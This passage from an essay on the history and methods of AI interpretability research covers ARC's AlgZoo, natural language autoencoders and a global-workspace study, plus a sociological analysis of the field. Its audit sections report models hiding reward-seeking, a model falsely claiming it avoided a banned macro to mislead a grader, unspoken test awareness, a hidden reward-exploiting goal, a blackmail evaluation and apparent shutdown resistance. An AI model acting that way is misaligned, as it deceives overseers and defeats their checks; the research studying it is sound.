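and look for a split in which only a few parts matter for any one input. If P₁ matters only for French and P₂ only for computer code, a researcher could remove P₂ while the model reads French without changing the output. Each part would then be a candidate for a mechanism. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* still treated the discovery of such parts in dense models as something for the future.

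### AlgZoo and the meaning of full understanding

Sparse models and attribution graphs both leave open how much of a network somebody has to explain before they understand it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, proposed an unusually strict answer. It considers a model explained when somebody can calculate the model's accuracy from its weights, without just running it on examples. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

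The smallest model that ARC discusses has 10 weights and receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores has the form

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but change between six regions of the plane of possible inputs. The model is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. In four regions, it is enough to check which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. From this ARC calculated an error rate of one in 2π × 2,048, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. To estimate it as precisely from examples, ARC would have needed tens of thousands of them.

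ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete by adding up the surprise in the facts it relies on. A yes-or-no fact that could have gone either way counts as one bit. For the 10-weight model, ARC checked 14 such facts about the signs and sizes of the weights and 4 about the coefficients. The two near-equalities counted as 11 bits each, for a total of 40 bits. Training also uses bits to select a good set of weights from all the possible ones. An explanation is complete if it contains no more bits of surprise than training used, and ARC thought that 40 bits plausibly met this standard.

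ARC more or less understands a model with 32 weights, but not one with 432. The larger model finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC found that one of its neurons stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. Other neurons compute the maximum with one number left out, which changes the result only if that number was the largest. In the list 3, 9, 5, for example, leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 5, the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a model by hand that was 99 per cent accurate. But ARC had explained only 5 of the trained model's 16 neurons in this way, and most of the other 11 had denser connections.

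ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this model's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. This is hard because, with 1,000 random examples, sampling would have a typical error of √(0.953 × 0.047 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points.

ARC concluded that ambitious researchers had put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, and too much into partly understanding extremely complex ones. ARC's standard may be stricter than safety requires, since a developer who wants to know whether a model is lying doesn't need to calculate the model's accuracy from its weights. But large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. If researchers can't fully explain 432 weights that do one of these tasks, they are far from fully explaining a model that does all of them and much else.

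### Tools that describe activations in words

Anthropic's researchers also had practical difficulties with their earlier tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and attribution graphs had taught them a lot but "don't speak for themselves", because the tools' outputs are still complex. Researchers have therefore trained language models to read activations and describe them.

One version, the activation oracle, answers questions such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answer, for example because they told the model beforehand what to talk about. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question to the oracles they trained could change a score by 10 per cent, and that the oracles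 confidently invented answers. When asked to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The researchers said that their simple training method probably made both problems worse.

Their own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs no questions or known answers. It consists of two language models. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second receives only z and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise

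loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of text, which left the NLA able to account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

SAEs also learn by reconstructing activations, but an SAE is limited to a fixed dictionary, while an NLA can produce any text. This makes an NLA more expressive but also less constrained, because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions.

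### How researchers checked the descriptions

To test whether the two models had developed a private code that only looked like English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seemed to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also ran five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. The descriptions generally became more informative with training, although some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers noted that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores do not show that NLAs are better than simpler methods.

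Many descriptions contained false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements about a text's general theme were more often true than those about names or quotations. Statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than those that appeared once. Training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false statements. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for repeated themes and confirming important conclusions by other methods.

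These checks apply to statements about the text a model is reading, which anyone can compare with the text. Nobody can directly check statements about what the model is thinking, and these may be less reliable. The best evidence for them comes from interventions. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model now gave odd numbers much more often. Because they changed nothing else in the descriptions, the vector probably did not simply promote odd numbers. A similar attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

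### Audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

NLAs proved most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers could test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

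In another test, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the idea that the model had relied on its own answer, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 had a stronger influence than one for numbers ending in 92.

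During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, researchers examined a training task that prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming it had not. According to the NLA, the model was thinking about how a grader would judge the work and saw the line as a way to mislead the grader. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

The researchers also looked for models that suspected a test without saying so, which Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not easily measure. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if any description mentioned a test. On a sample of ordinary programming work, this happened in 2 of 50 cases, both conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.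 The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards suspecting a test.

These changes suggest that the measure tracks something real, but it misses cases. On an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected test awareness less often than the model wrote that it was being tested. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to these remarks did not mention a test. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

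### A hidden goal without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated Marks and colleagues' auditing game, this time with AI agents looking for the model's secret goal, which was to exploit known flaws in the reward model. Google DeepMind thought access to the training data had made the original search easier, and some of the agents did not have it. Agents that could talk to the model and use an NLA sometimes identified the goal. SAEs did not reliably help, with or without the training data. They had latents for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected the quirks.

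This is a better test of discovery than researchers had for SAEs in 2025, because it separates the tool from the data, but it still gave the NLA some advantages. The researchers built the NLA from a copy of the model with the secret goal, so it had already learned from the documents that described the goal. Developers could do the same in a real audit, but they would find it harder to choose the right layer. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer that earlier work had shown to contain a feature for the reward model's flaws. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the quirks but not the reward model. Auditors who don't know what a model is hiding would also not know which layer to use, and might have to try several.

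When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the incriminating documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

### The workspace paper

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which does not fit either side well. It draws on global workspace theory, a theory about the brain which holds that most mental processing is automatic, but a small part enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and a person can report it. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether language models have something similar, without taking a position on whether the models have experiences.

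They looked for activations that a model is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change to an activation h at one layer would change the activation h_final at the last layer, at the same token or a later one:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

They averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying h by J and passing the result through the model's normal output step gives a ranked list of the words the activation makes the model more likely to output. The averaging matters because a concept can have different effects in different contexts. A representation of France may lead to "Paris" when somebody asks for a capital and to "euro" when they ask for a currency, but across many contexts it should make "France" itself more likely.

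Gurnee and colleagues call the representations that this method picks out the J-space. These representations account for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activations, but they affect much more than what the model says. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and named the franc as the country's old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. It could also silently calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, and its J-space contained first 9 and then 7.

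At Anthropic's invitation, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues reviewed the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, welcomed the parallels but noted that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity that are largely absent in a language model.

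Nanda's review was mostly about whether the J-space is real and useful. He was convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory, and that the lens gives approximate access to it. One of his reasons was a test with questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" Replacing "France" inside the model changed the final answer, and in the layers where Gurnee and colleagues located the workspace, this worked much better than replacing "Paris". If replacing "France" had worked only because the two words have similar directions, replacing "Paris" should have worked about as well.

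Nanda and two students then repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. They reproduced the results on translation and spelling mistakes, but not those on poetry or arithmetic, possibly because of their own errors or because the model was less capable. On questions like the one about champagne, replacing the final answer worked better than replacing the intermediate step. Nanda suspected that the questions had been too easy. The general claim therefore has support from a second model, but one of his main reasons for believing it did not hold in that model.

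Gurnee and colleagues asked how models are organised and did not need a proxy task to answer the question. In that respect, their work resembles ambitious interpretability, though they did not attempt a complete account. The lens misses any concept that does not correspond to a single token, and most of a model's processing lies outside the J-space. They also used the lens in audits. When the model was given invented search results, the lens returned words such as "fake" and "injection", which suggested that the model represented the results as a possible attempt to manipulate it. Nanda said he would not have thought of that explanation on first reading.

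Nanda distinguished variable interpretability, which identifies what a model represents, from algorithm interpretability, which explains how the model computes it. The lens mostly does the first, but he and his students found a possible exception. When Qwen read ambiguous sentences, the lens often returned Chinese phrases that mean "what does this mean". When they steered the model away from these phrases and gave it the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead of recognising the pun. Nanda regarded this as preliminary evidence that the phrases mark a step in which the model works out what a sentence means.

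### Criticism of scores and verbal descriptions

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* cites the NLA research as an example of higher scores replacing understanding. This criticism only partly fits. The training score measures reconstruction, which does not guarantee understanding, but the researchers also traced the Russian replies to a fault in the training data, which would have been a discovery about the model whatever the score. The criticism applies better to the auditing game, where the main result was how often agents succeeded. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports, then finalized them before grading all the runs.

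False descriptions are harder to deal with, especially when researchers use one tool to check another. Gurnee and colleagues compared auditing agents using the lens, SAEs or NLAs on cases that NLAs had helped to explain. The lens did somewhat better than SAEs and about as well as NLAs in some settings. Nanda found the comparison useful but did not trust NLAs enough to be sure the supposedly correct answers were right. He also thought agreement between the lens and NLAs was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both rely on how a model represents words.

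Fraser-Taliente and colleagues responded to part of this problem by arguing that unprompted descriptions deserve more trust than answers to questions. If researchers ask an activation oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. An NLA gets no such cue, so a lucky guess is less likely, but its description can still be invented, as the errors about Korean history show.

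Many pragmatic researchers also read the model's own chain of thought, as Nanda's team did when Gemini seemed to resist being shut down. Nanda does not expect reading the chain of thought to work forever. Models write out intermediate steps because they can do only a limited amount of reasoning before each token. As they become able to reason more internally, they will have less need to write down the steps that matter most for safety. He sees tools like the lens as a useful backup. But if future models reason in activations instead of words, their representations may drift away from human language, and then tools that translate activations into words may fail too.

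### What each side has taken from the other

Nanda, a leading pragmatic researcher, still values basic science. In his review of Gurnee and colleagues' work, he found the claim that models have a working memory by far the most interesting part, and was only partly persuaded that the lens was practically useful. He expected the lens to help auditors think of explanations but not to confirm them. He now described SAEs, which his team had given a lower priority the year before, as useful but limited, and expected them to capture more of the important concepts than the lens does.

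Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a product of the ambitious programme, an attribution graph, to check what an NLA suggested about the rigged tool. Some people have worked on both kinds of project. Dan Mossing, for example, co-wrote both OpenAI's research on sparse models and Anthropic's on NLAs.

On the ambitious side, Gao and colleagues suggested training sparse models to imitate a leading model only on narrow but important tasks, such as deception or refusal. They accepted that this might not lead to full reverse-engineering, but thought it could help developers argue that a system is safe. ARC also judges its explanations against the simplest available method, random sampling, a kind of comparison that pragmatic researchers insist on. It says it is more interested in uses such as estimating the probability of very rare events than in understanding for its own sake. It describes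 its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

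## Does the history fit Abbott's pattern, or did evidence decide?

By 2026, pragmatic researchers were defending basic science, and ambitious ones were comparing their explanations with simple baselines. This fits Abbott's theory, in which each side ends up with the other's concerns. But each side may also have borrowed from the other because it saw that the other's methods worked.

The two explanations predict different things about how researchers reached their positions. If Abbott is right, the same opposition should recur inside each camp, a researcher's label should depend on who they are being compared with, and the winners should take over the losers' concerns. If evidence decided, researchers should have switched after tests to whichever approach had done better, whether they had founded the old one or had just joined the field. They should also be willing to switch back if later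 results reversed the earlier ones.

Three splits need checking. Mechanistic researchers split from those who used saliency maps, attention and probes. Representation engineers then split from circuits researchers, and pragmatic researchers split from ambitious ones.

### One opposition or several

These separations look like ordinary branching, since each seems to have been about something different. Olah's group disagreed with saliency researchers about what to explain, Zou and colleagues disagreed with circuits researchers about the unit of study, and Nanda's team disagreed with Gao about the aim of the research.

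But Abbott's list of fractal distinctions includes pure versus applied, and he uses Kant to show how such a distinction can recur. Kant separated pure reason, which concerns knowledge of nature, from practical reason, which concerns free moral action. He then identified the art of governing, which relies on knowing how people usually behave, as a practical side of pure reason. The dispute between Gao and Nanda's team is largely between pure and applied research. If the earlier disputes were too, all three separations repeat the same opposition.

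The 2023 dispute was partly between pure and practical research, since Zou and colleagues argued that working with representations could already make models safer. That opposition is harder to find in the separation from earlier research. The newcomers wanted a more complete understanding of networks, as pure researchers would, but many of them had the practical aim of preventing a catastrophe.

Since 2025 the opposition has also appeared among pragmatic researchers. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind divides its projects into focused ones, which start from a task, and exploratory ones, which start from curiosity. The team denies that its programme is "applied interpretability", which it defines as solving a present-day problem, such as monitoring for misuse, for its own sake. It uses tasks on current models only to check progress towards safe AGI. The team is therefore more applied than Gao,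 but closer to pure research than an engineer who builds misuse monitors.

NLP researchers had a similar argument. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined a common criticism that interpretability research rarely shows how to improve a model. Of the 138 people they surveyed, 133 considered the research important, but respondents also called for more practical recommendations. The argument took place before the main SAE comparisons, in a community whose work mechanistic researchers often overlooked.

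Abbott also suggests a looser standard for what counts as the same opposition. In a note on the digital humanities, he explains that one half of a label such as "quantitative-qualitative" refers to the method and the other half to the underlying purpose. Interpretability research could be labeled the same way, with the starting point as the method and the aim as the purpose. This works only if researchers who start from components usually want understanding and those who start from concepts usually want something to use.

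### Twelve works in a two-by-two table

Abbott points out that perfectly associated distinctions are really one. To check whether that applies here, the table below sorts twelve works by where they start and what they mainly aim at.

| | Understanding | Use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottom-up** | 5: *Zoom In*; the indirect-object study; *Toy Models of Superposition*; the weight-sparse transformers; *AlgZoo* | 2: the SAE probes for harmful intent; the auditing game for hidden objectives | 7 |
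| **Top-down** | 2: the refusal direction; the global workspace study | 3: *Representation Engineering*; *Inference-Time Intervention*; the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 |
| **Total** | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The phi coefficient measures how closely two such distinctions go together. If a and b are the counts in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

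It is 1 when the distinctions match perfectly in the expected direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Here

φ = (5 × 3 − 2 × 2) / √(7 × 5 × 7 × 5) = 11/35 ≈ 0.31

so the two distinctions overlap but are far from being one.

The figure illustrates the method and does not measure the field. The sample is hand-picked, and several of the classifications are debatable. For instance, the auditing game counts as bottom-up because of its SAEs, but the teams also used other tools. The refusal study explained a behaviour but also showed how to switch it off. Moving it to the "use" column would raise φ to 0.51, while moving *Representation Engineering* to "understanding" would lower it to 0.12. Even if the classifications were certain, twelve works would be too few to rule out chance. If the seven "understanding" labels were assigned at random, five or more would go to bottom-up works about 31 per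 cent of the time.

The starting point and the aim may have been linked in the earlier works but not in the later ones, which a larger study could test. The five works from before 2024 all lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, so φ is 1 for them, while for the seven later works it is −0.17. However, adding just Hewitt and Liang's 2019 probes, which started from a concept but aimed at understanding, would lower the earlier figure to 0.71.

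Abbott would welcome such a change. He praises the sociologist John Mohr for studying cultural symbols with formal, quantitative methods when most people interested in symbols preferred interpretation. Mohr separated two distinctions that usually went together, which opened up a kind of research few had tried. Using SAEs to search for a hidden goal similarly applies a bottom-up tool to a practical question about the whole model.

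### Whether the winners took over the losers' concerns

The closest match to remapping is the return of gradient-based attribution, a relative of the saliency maps that mechanistic researchers had set out to replace. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that these researchers have presented attention patterns as maps of which input words matter. They took over the old concern, but they check such maps with causal experiments more often than earlier researchers did, which is a remedy for the maps' best-known fault.

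Nanda's team had built its reputation on mechanistic work, but it began using steering and probes, the methods of the top-down camp, after simple probes had done better than its own SAEs. If evidence decided, we would expect a group to adopt a rival's method because it works better. The change also resembles remapping, but remapping follows a victory, and the team switched after its own method had done worse.

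Members of a remapped camp also still think of themselves as "really A", whereas Google DeepMind states that the new programme is not mechanistic interpretability. This counts against remapping, but less strongly because the team kept its name and recommends the programme as the natural way for mechanistic researchers to have an impact. Other researchers have broadened the term to cover the team's current work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, includes steering vectors among mechanistic methods. The field may therefore be absorbing top-down methods under the old name, even though the team that made the most prominent change says it has left the old category.

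It is too early to look for remapping between the ambitious and pragmatic camps because neither has lost. Google DeepMind thought most people in the field were not taking a pragmatic approach, though it found this hard to judge.

### Shifting labels and returning ideas

The use of labels fits Abbott's pattern best. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao lists Anthropic's circuit tracing, the method behind its attribution graphs, as an ambitious approach that gives up some rigour to work on large models. Google DeepMind cites a discovery made with the same method, that models plan ahead, as a useful result of highly incomplete understanding. Both sides can therefore claim the same work. Some researchers have also narrowed the meaning of "mechanistic" while others have broadened it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a proposal to reserve the word for explanations that trace the whole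 causal path from input to output, which would exclude even induction heads.

But this is weak evidence for the rest of the theory, because researchers can argue about what to call a method and still choose it for its test results.

Old ideas have also come back. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the newer community repeated earlier findings and earlier debates, such as whether correlations are enough and how flexible a probe should be. NLP researchers were working on sparse representations by 2018, five years before SAEs became popular in mechanistic interpretability. This pattern fits Abbott's account only if the winners lost sight of the older ideas by renaming them. Most of the newcomers had not known about those ideas, because they came from outside NLP.

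The same thing happened in the study of social networks. *Scale-Free Identity* (Lietz 2016) describes how physicists entered the field in the late 1990s and announced a new science. Two of them showed in 1999 that networks can develop a few very large hubs if well-connected members attract new connections faster. They did not know that the founder of social network analysis had observed uneven numbers of connections in 1938, or that another physicist, Derek de Solla Price, had already formulated the mechanism. Some established researchers resented this for years. Ideas can therefore return under new names because people arrive from another discipline, without any cycle of victory and defeat.

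Neither kind of forgetting is needed to explain the return of linear probes in 2025. Researchers used them as baselines because they knew them well, and kept using them because they outperformed the methods they were compared with.

### Growth, resources and careers

Abbott ties fractal conflict to scarce resources, but interpretability has grown quickly on every available count. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in the academic database Scopus returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), the topic grew 3.7-fold to reach 100 papers across three venues in 2025, and this growth did not come at the expense of any similar topic. Mosbach and colleagues looked at interpretability in the broader sense and found that the number of papers at two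 leading NLP conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of the conference tracks they compared. These counts cover different literatures and do not form a single series.

None of them separates bottom-up from top-down work or ambitious from pragmatic work, so they can't show which side grew. They also count papers, while Abbott's argument depends on jobs and funding. The best evidence here is an estimate of the number of people from Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in July 2025. He says that mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

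Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability attracted too many people compared with newer areas of AI safety, partly because it is so interesting and has good teaching materials. His team later argued about what an additional researcher should do, so even in a growing field the dispute was partly over how to allocate scarce talent. But people who disagreed about the aim did not have to compete for the same jobs, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC each had their own researchers. Abbott expects ordinary branching under those conditions.

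That could change. According to Abbott, American disciplines survive great changes in their ideas because universities organise teaching and hiring by department. Interpretability depends much more on companies and charities. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that the AI safety community might turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some generous funding with it. If that happened, the remaining researchers would be in the position Abbott describes.

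Careers fit the theory even less well. Newcomers did lead the move into language models, but they were not junior members of NLP rebelling against their teachers. In 2025 the founders were the ones who left. Nanda had helped create the field, and the researchers who lowered the priority of SAEs had built some of the best-known ones. Meanwhile, younger people were taking up the approach the founders were giving up. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote a Cornell professor who said in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability was what most excited researchers who had not yet started a PhD. A year later, Nanda complained to Wiblin that some people were still doing the kind of work popular three years before, such as interpreting small algorithmic tasks.

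### Which came first, the arguments or the tests

If tests caused a change of mind, they must have come before it. The main cases divide fairly evenly.

| Argument or change of mind | Most relevant test | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Olah's group criticises saliency maps, 2018 | Randomisation test, later in 2018 | Argument |
| Redwood Research gives up interpretability | Its own causal scrubbing results, a few months earlier | Test |
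| Casper and Charbel-Raphaël demand useful results, February and August 2023 | SAE comparisons, early 2025 | Argument |
| Zou and colleagues propose starting from representations, 2023 | SAE comparisons, early 2025 | Argument |
| Nanda's team gives SAEs a lower priority, March 2025 | Its own test on harmful intent | Test |
| Nanda says he no longer expects full reverse-engineering, July 2025 | SAE comparisons, early 2025 | Test |

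Critics of an approach made most of the arguments that preceded tests, and the people who changed their minds after tests had built or used it. Nanda's team could have read Casper's case for usefulness in February 2023, but it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and changed its priorities only after its own experiment failed. Google DeepMind says it would have struggled to reach that conclusion with any confidence without tasks like those in the experiment. This change of priorities is the strongest evidence that results mattered, because the team had predicted the opposite result and had an interest in being right.

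The tests do not explain all of the team's decisions. They showed that probes and prompting often worked better than SAEs, but not that researchers should limit exploration to two weeks or study models without looking inside them. Those recommendations came from the team's wider experience and years of discussion. Google DeepMind thanks Shah for being right about many of its points well before the team was, and says that even the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an illustration, not the real reason for its views.

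The results have not yet fully reversed, but two responses suggest how people would react if they did. Google DeepMind says it would welcome a complex method from ambitious research if the method verifiably worked on an important task. Charbel-Raphaël became somewhat less critical after the first large SAEs turned out better than he had expected. Both responses fit the explanation that evidence decided, though Google DeepMind's is only a promise, which is weaker evidence than an actual change of mind.

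### Choosing tools and choosing aims

The tests compared tools for a given job, such as detecting harmful requests. They may be unable to show which aim is better, because the two sides count different things as progress. Gao measures progress by faithfulness, while Google DeepMind measures even ambitious work by results on tasks, which it admits may be controversial.

A result that one side counts as a success could give the other no reason to change its aim. Suppose a new method explained every circuit in a small language model and passed causal scrubbing, but produced no better detector than a linear probe. Gao would have good reason to call this a breakthrough, while Nanda's team would still be waiting for a practical benefit. Now suppose a steering vector stopped every known jailbreak for three generations of models, but nobody could say why. Nanda's team could call it a success, and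 Gao could reply that nobody would know when it was about to fail.

Evidence can still affect the choice of aim by showing how feasible an aim is. The compute that sparse models require and ARC's difficulty explaining a model with only 432 weights are reasons to expect complete understanding to take a long time. A full explanation of a model the size of GPT-1 would be a reason to expect it sooner.

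The two standards also overlap. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction as a task if the predicted behaviour matters for safety. Gao and colleagues made a falsifiable prediction when they worked out that their model would close long nested Python lists incorrectly, but closing brackets matters little for safety. An equally successful prediction about deception should satisfy both sides.

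Gao's claim that understanding makes safety methods last longer can also be tested. Researchers could take methods that work on current models, record which ones they can explain mechanistically, and try all of them on later models. If the explained methods failed less often, or if people had predicted their failures, even someone who cared only about practical results would have a reason to fund ambitious work.

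Some disagreement would remain after any such test, because people differ in the risks they are willing to take. Wiblin summarises Nanda's change of view as a move from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium-sized one. Nanda added that he was not sure the expected value of joining the field had fallen substantially. In a made-up example, a 5 per cent chance of a benefit of 100 and a 50 per cent chance of a benefit of 10 both have an expected value of 5. Evidence can change either probability, but if the expected values are equal, the choice depends on how much somebody prefers the more likely benefit. Nanda sees interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, which favours the safer bet. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that the point of research is to make big bets with big payoffs.

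### Other possible causes

More capable models may have mattered as much as any test. Google DeepMind says that researchers had for years expected models to behave differently under evaluation, but before 2025 had seen little more than models remarking that a question looked like a test. Nobody could have studied the problem in GPT-2 small. By 2025, more capable models had given researchers more useful things to do, which helps explain why demands for usefulness had so much more effect then than in 2023. This change doesn't fit neatly with either Abbott's pattern, since no old opposition had to return, or the view that evidence decided, since no method had beaten another.

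Short timelines are a less convincing cause. Google DeepMind says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, and Amodei called for more ambitious work even though he thought powerful AI might come soon. But a commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the ambitious programme partly because there might be more than a few years left. Beliefs about timing probably influence people's choices, but they do not determine them.

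A company might also prefer research that improves its products. Google DeepMind denies that the team had to prove itself useful to Google and says that it has a lot of autonomy. A team under pressure might say the same, so the denial is weak evidence. It matters more that critics such as Casper and Shlegeris, who did not work for companies developing AGI, had made the same case earlier, and that OpenAI employed people working towards full understanding. Employers' interests may have made the change easier, but they cannot explain why companies with similar interests supported different programmes.

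Access to the latest models favours pragmatic work more clearly. Lindsey's team had access to new Claude models, while Nanda's team had no such access to OpenAI's Codex models. Google DeepMind concedes that it benefits from access to advanced models, their training data and a lot of computing power, but believes its advice applies to outsiders too. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone could have done the shutdown study on a good open model. Access therefore affects which problems researchers can study more than which aims they choose. Gao, for example, chose to study small models while working at one of the best-equipped companies.

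### Whether any history would fit

Someone with enough imagination could describe almost any history as fractal. Abbott illustrates this with the Cantor set, which is made by removing the middle third of a line, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Without a scale, a viewer can't tell whether they are seeing the whole pattern or a tiny piece of it. Similarly, a historian who can choose both the scale and the opposition has many chances to find a repetition.

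A simple calculation shows how much this freedom matters. Suppose that a historian considers six oppositions, as many as Abbott lists for late twentieth-century social science, and that each has a one in four chance of appearing to recur by accident. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one appears to recur is

1 − (3/4)⁶ ≈ 0.82

The one-in-four figure is invented, but if each opposition has even a modest chance of matching, at least one probably will. So the recurrence of pure versus applied is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had named that opposition before looking at the history.

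Abbott's theory can still be tested, because some of its predictions could fail, and in this history some did. Interpretability divided while it was growing, founders led the largest change of aim, and Nanda's team said openly that it had left its old category. These facts are harder to reinterpret afterwards than an opposition is.

The idea that evidence decided needs the same scrutiny. A change of mind that follows a test may have another cause, and people tend to remember their reasons as better than they were. The explanation is most convincing where researchers recorded a prediction, saw it fail and then changed what they did, as in the harmful-intent study. It is much less convincing for the move into language models, because no such test came before it.

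A proper study would need far more than twelve works. Lietz collected 25,760 articles on social networks, published between 1916 and 2012, and used a computer to group them into five areas. He compared who wrote together, which works they cited and which words they used. He concluded that the field had mostly developed through distinctions that repeat within themselves, with social psychology as the exception. For interpretability, researchers would also have to include the blogs and forums where much of the early work appeared. They would need to choose the oppositions before reading the texts, and have several people classify each work separately without knowing which result would support which explanation.
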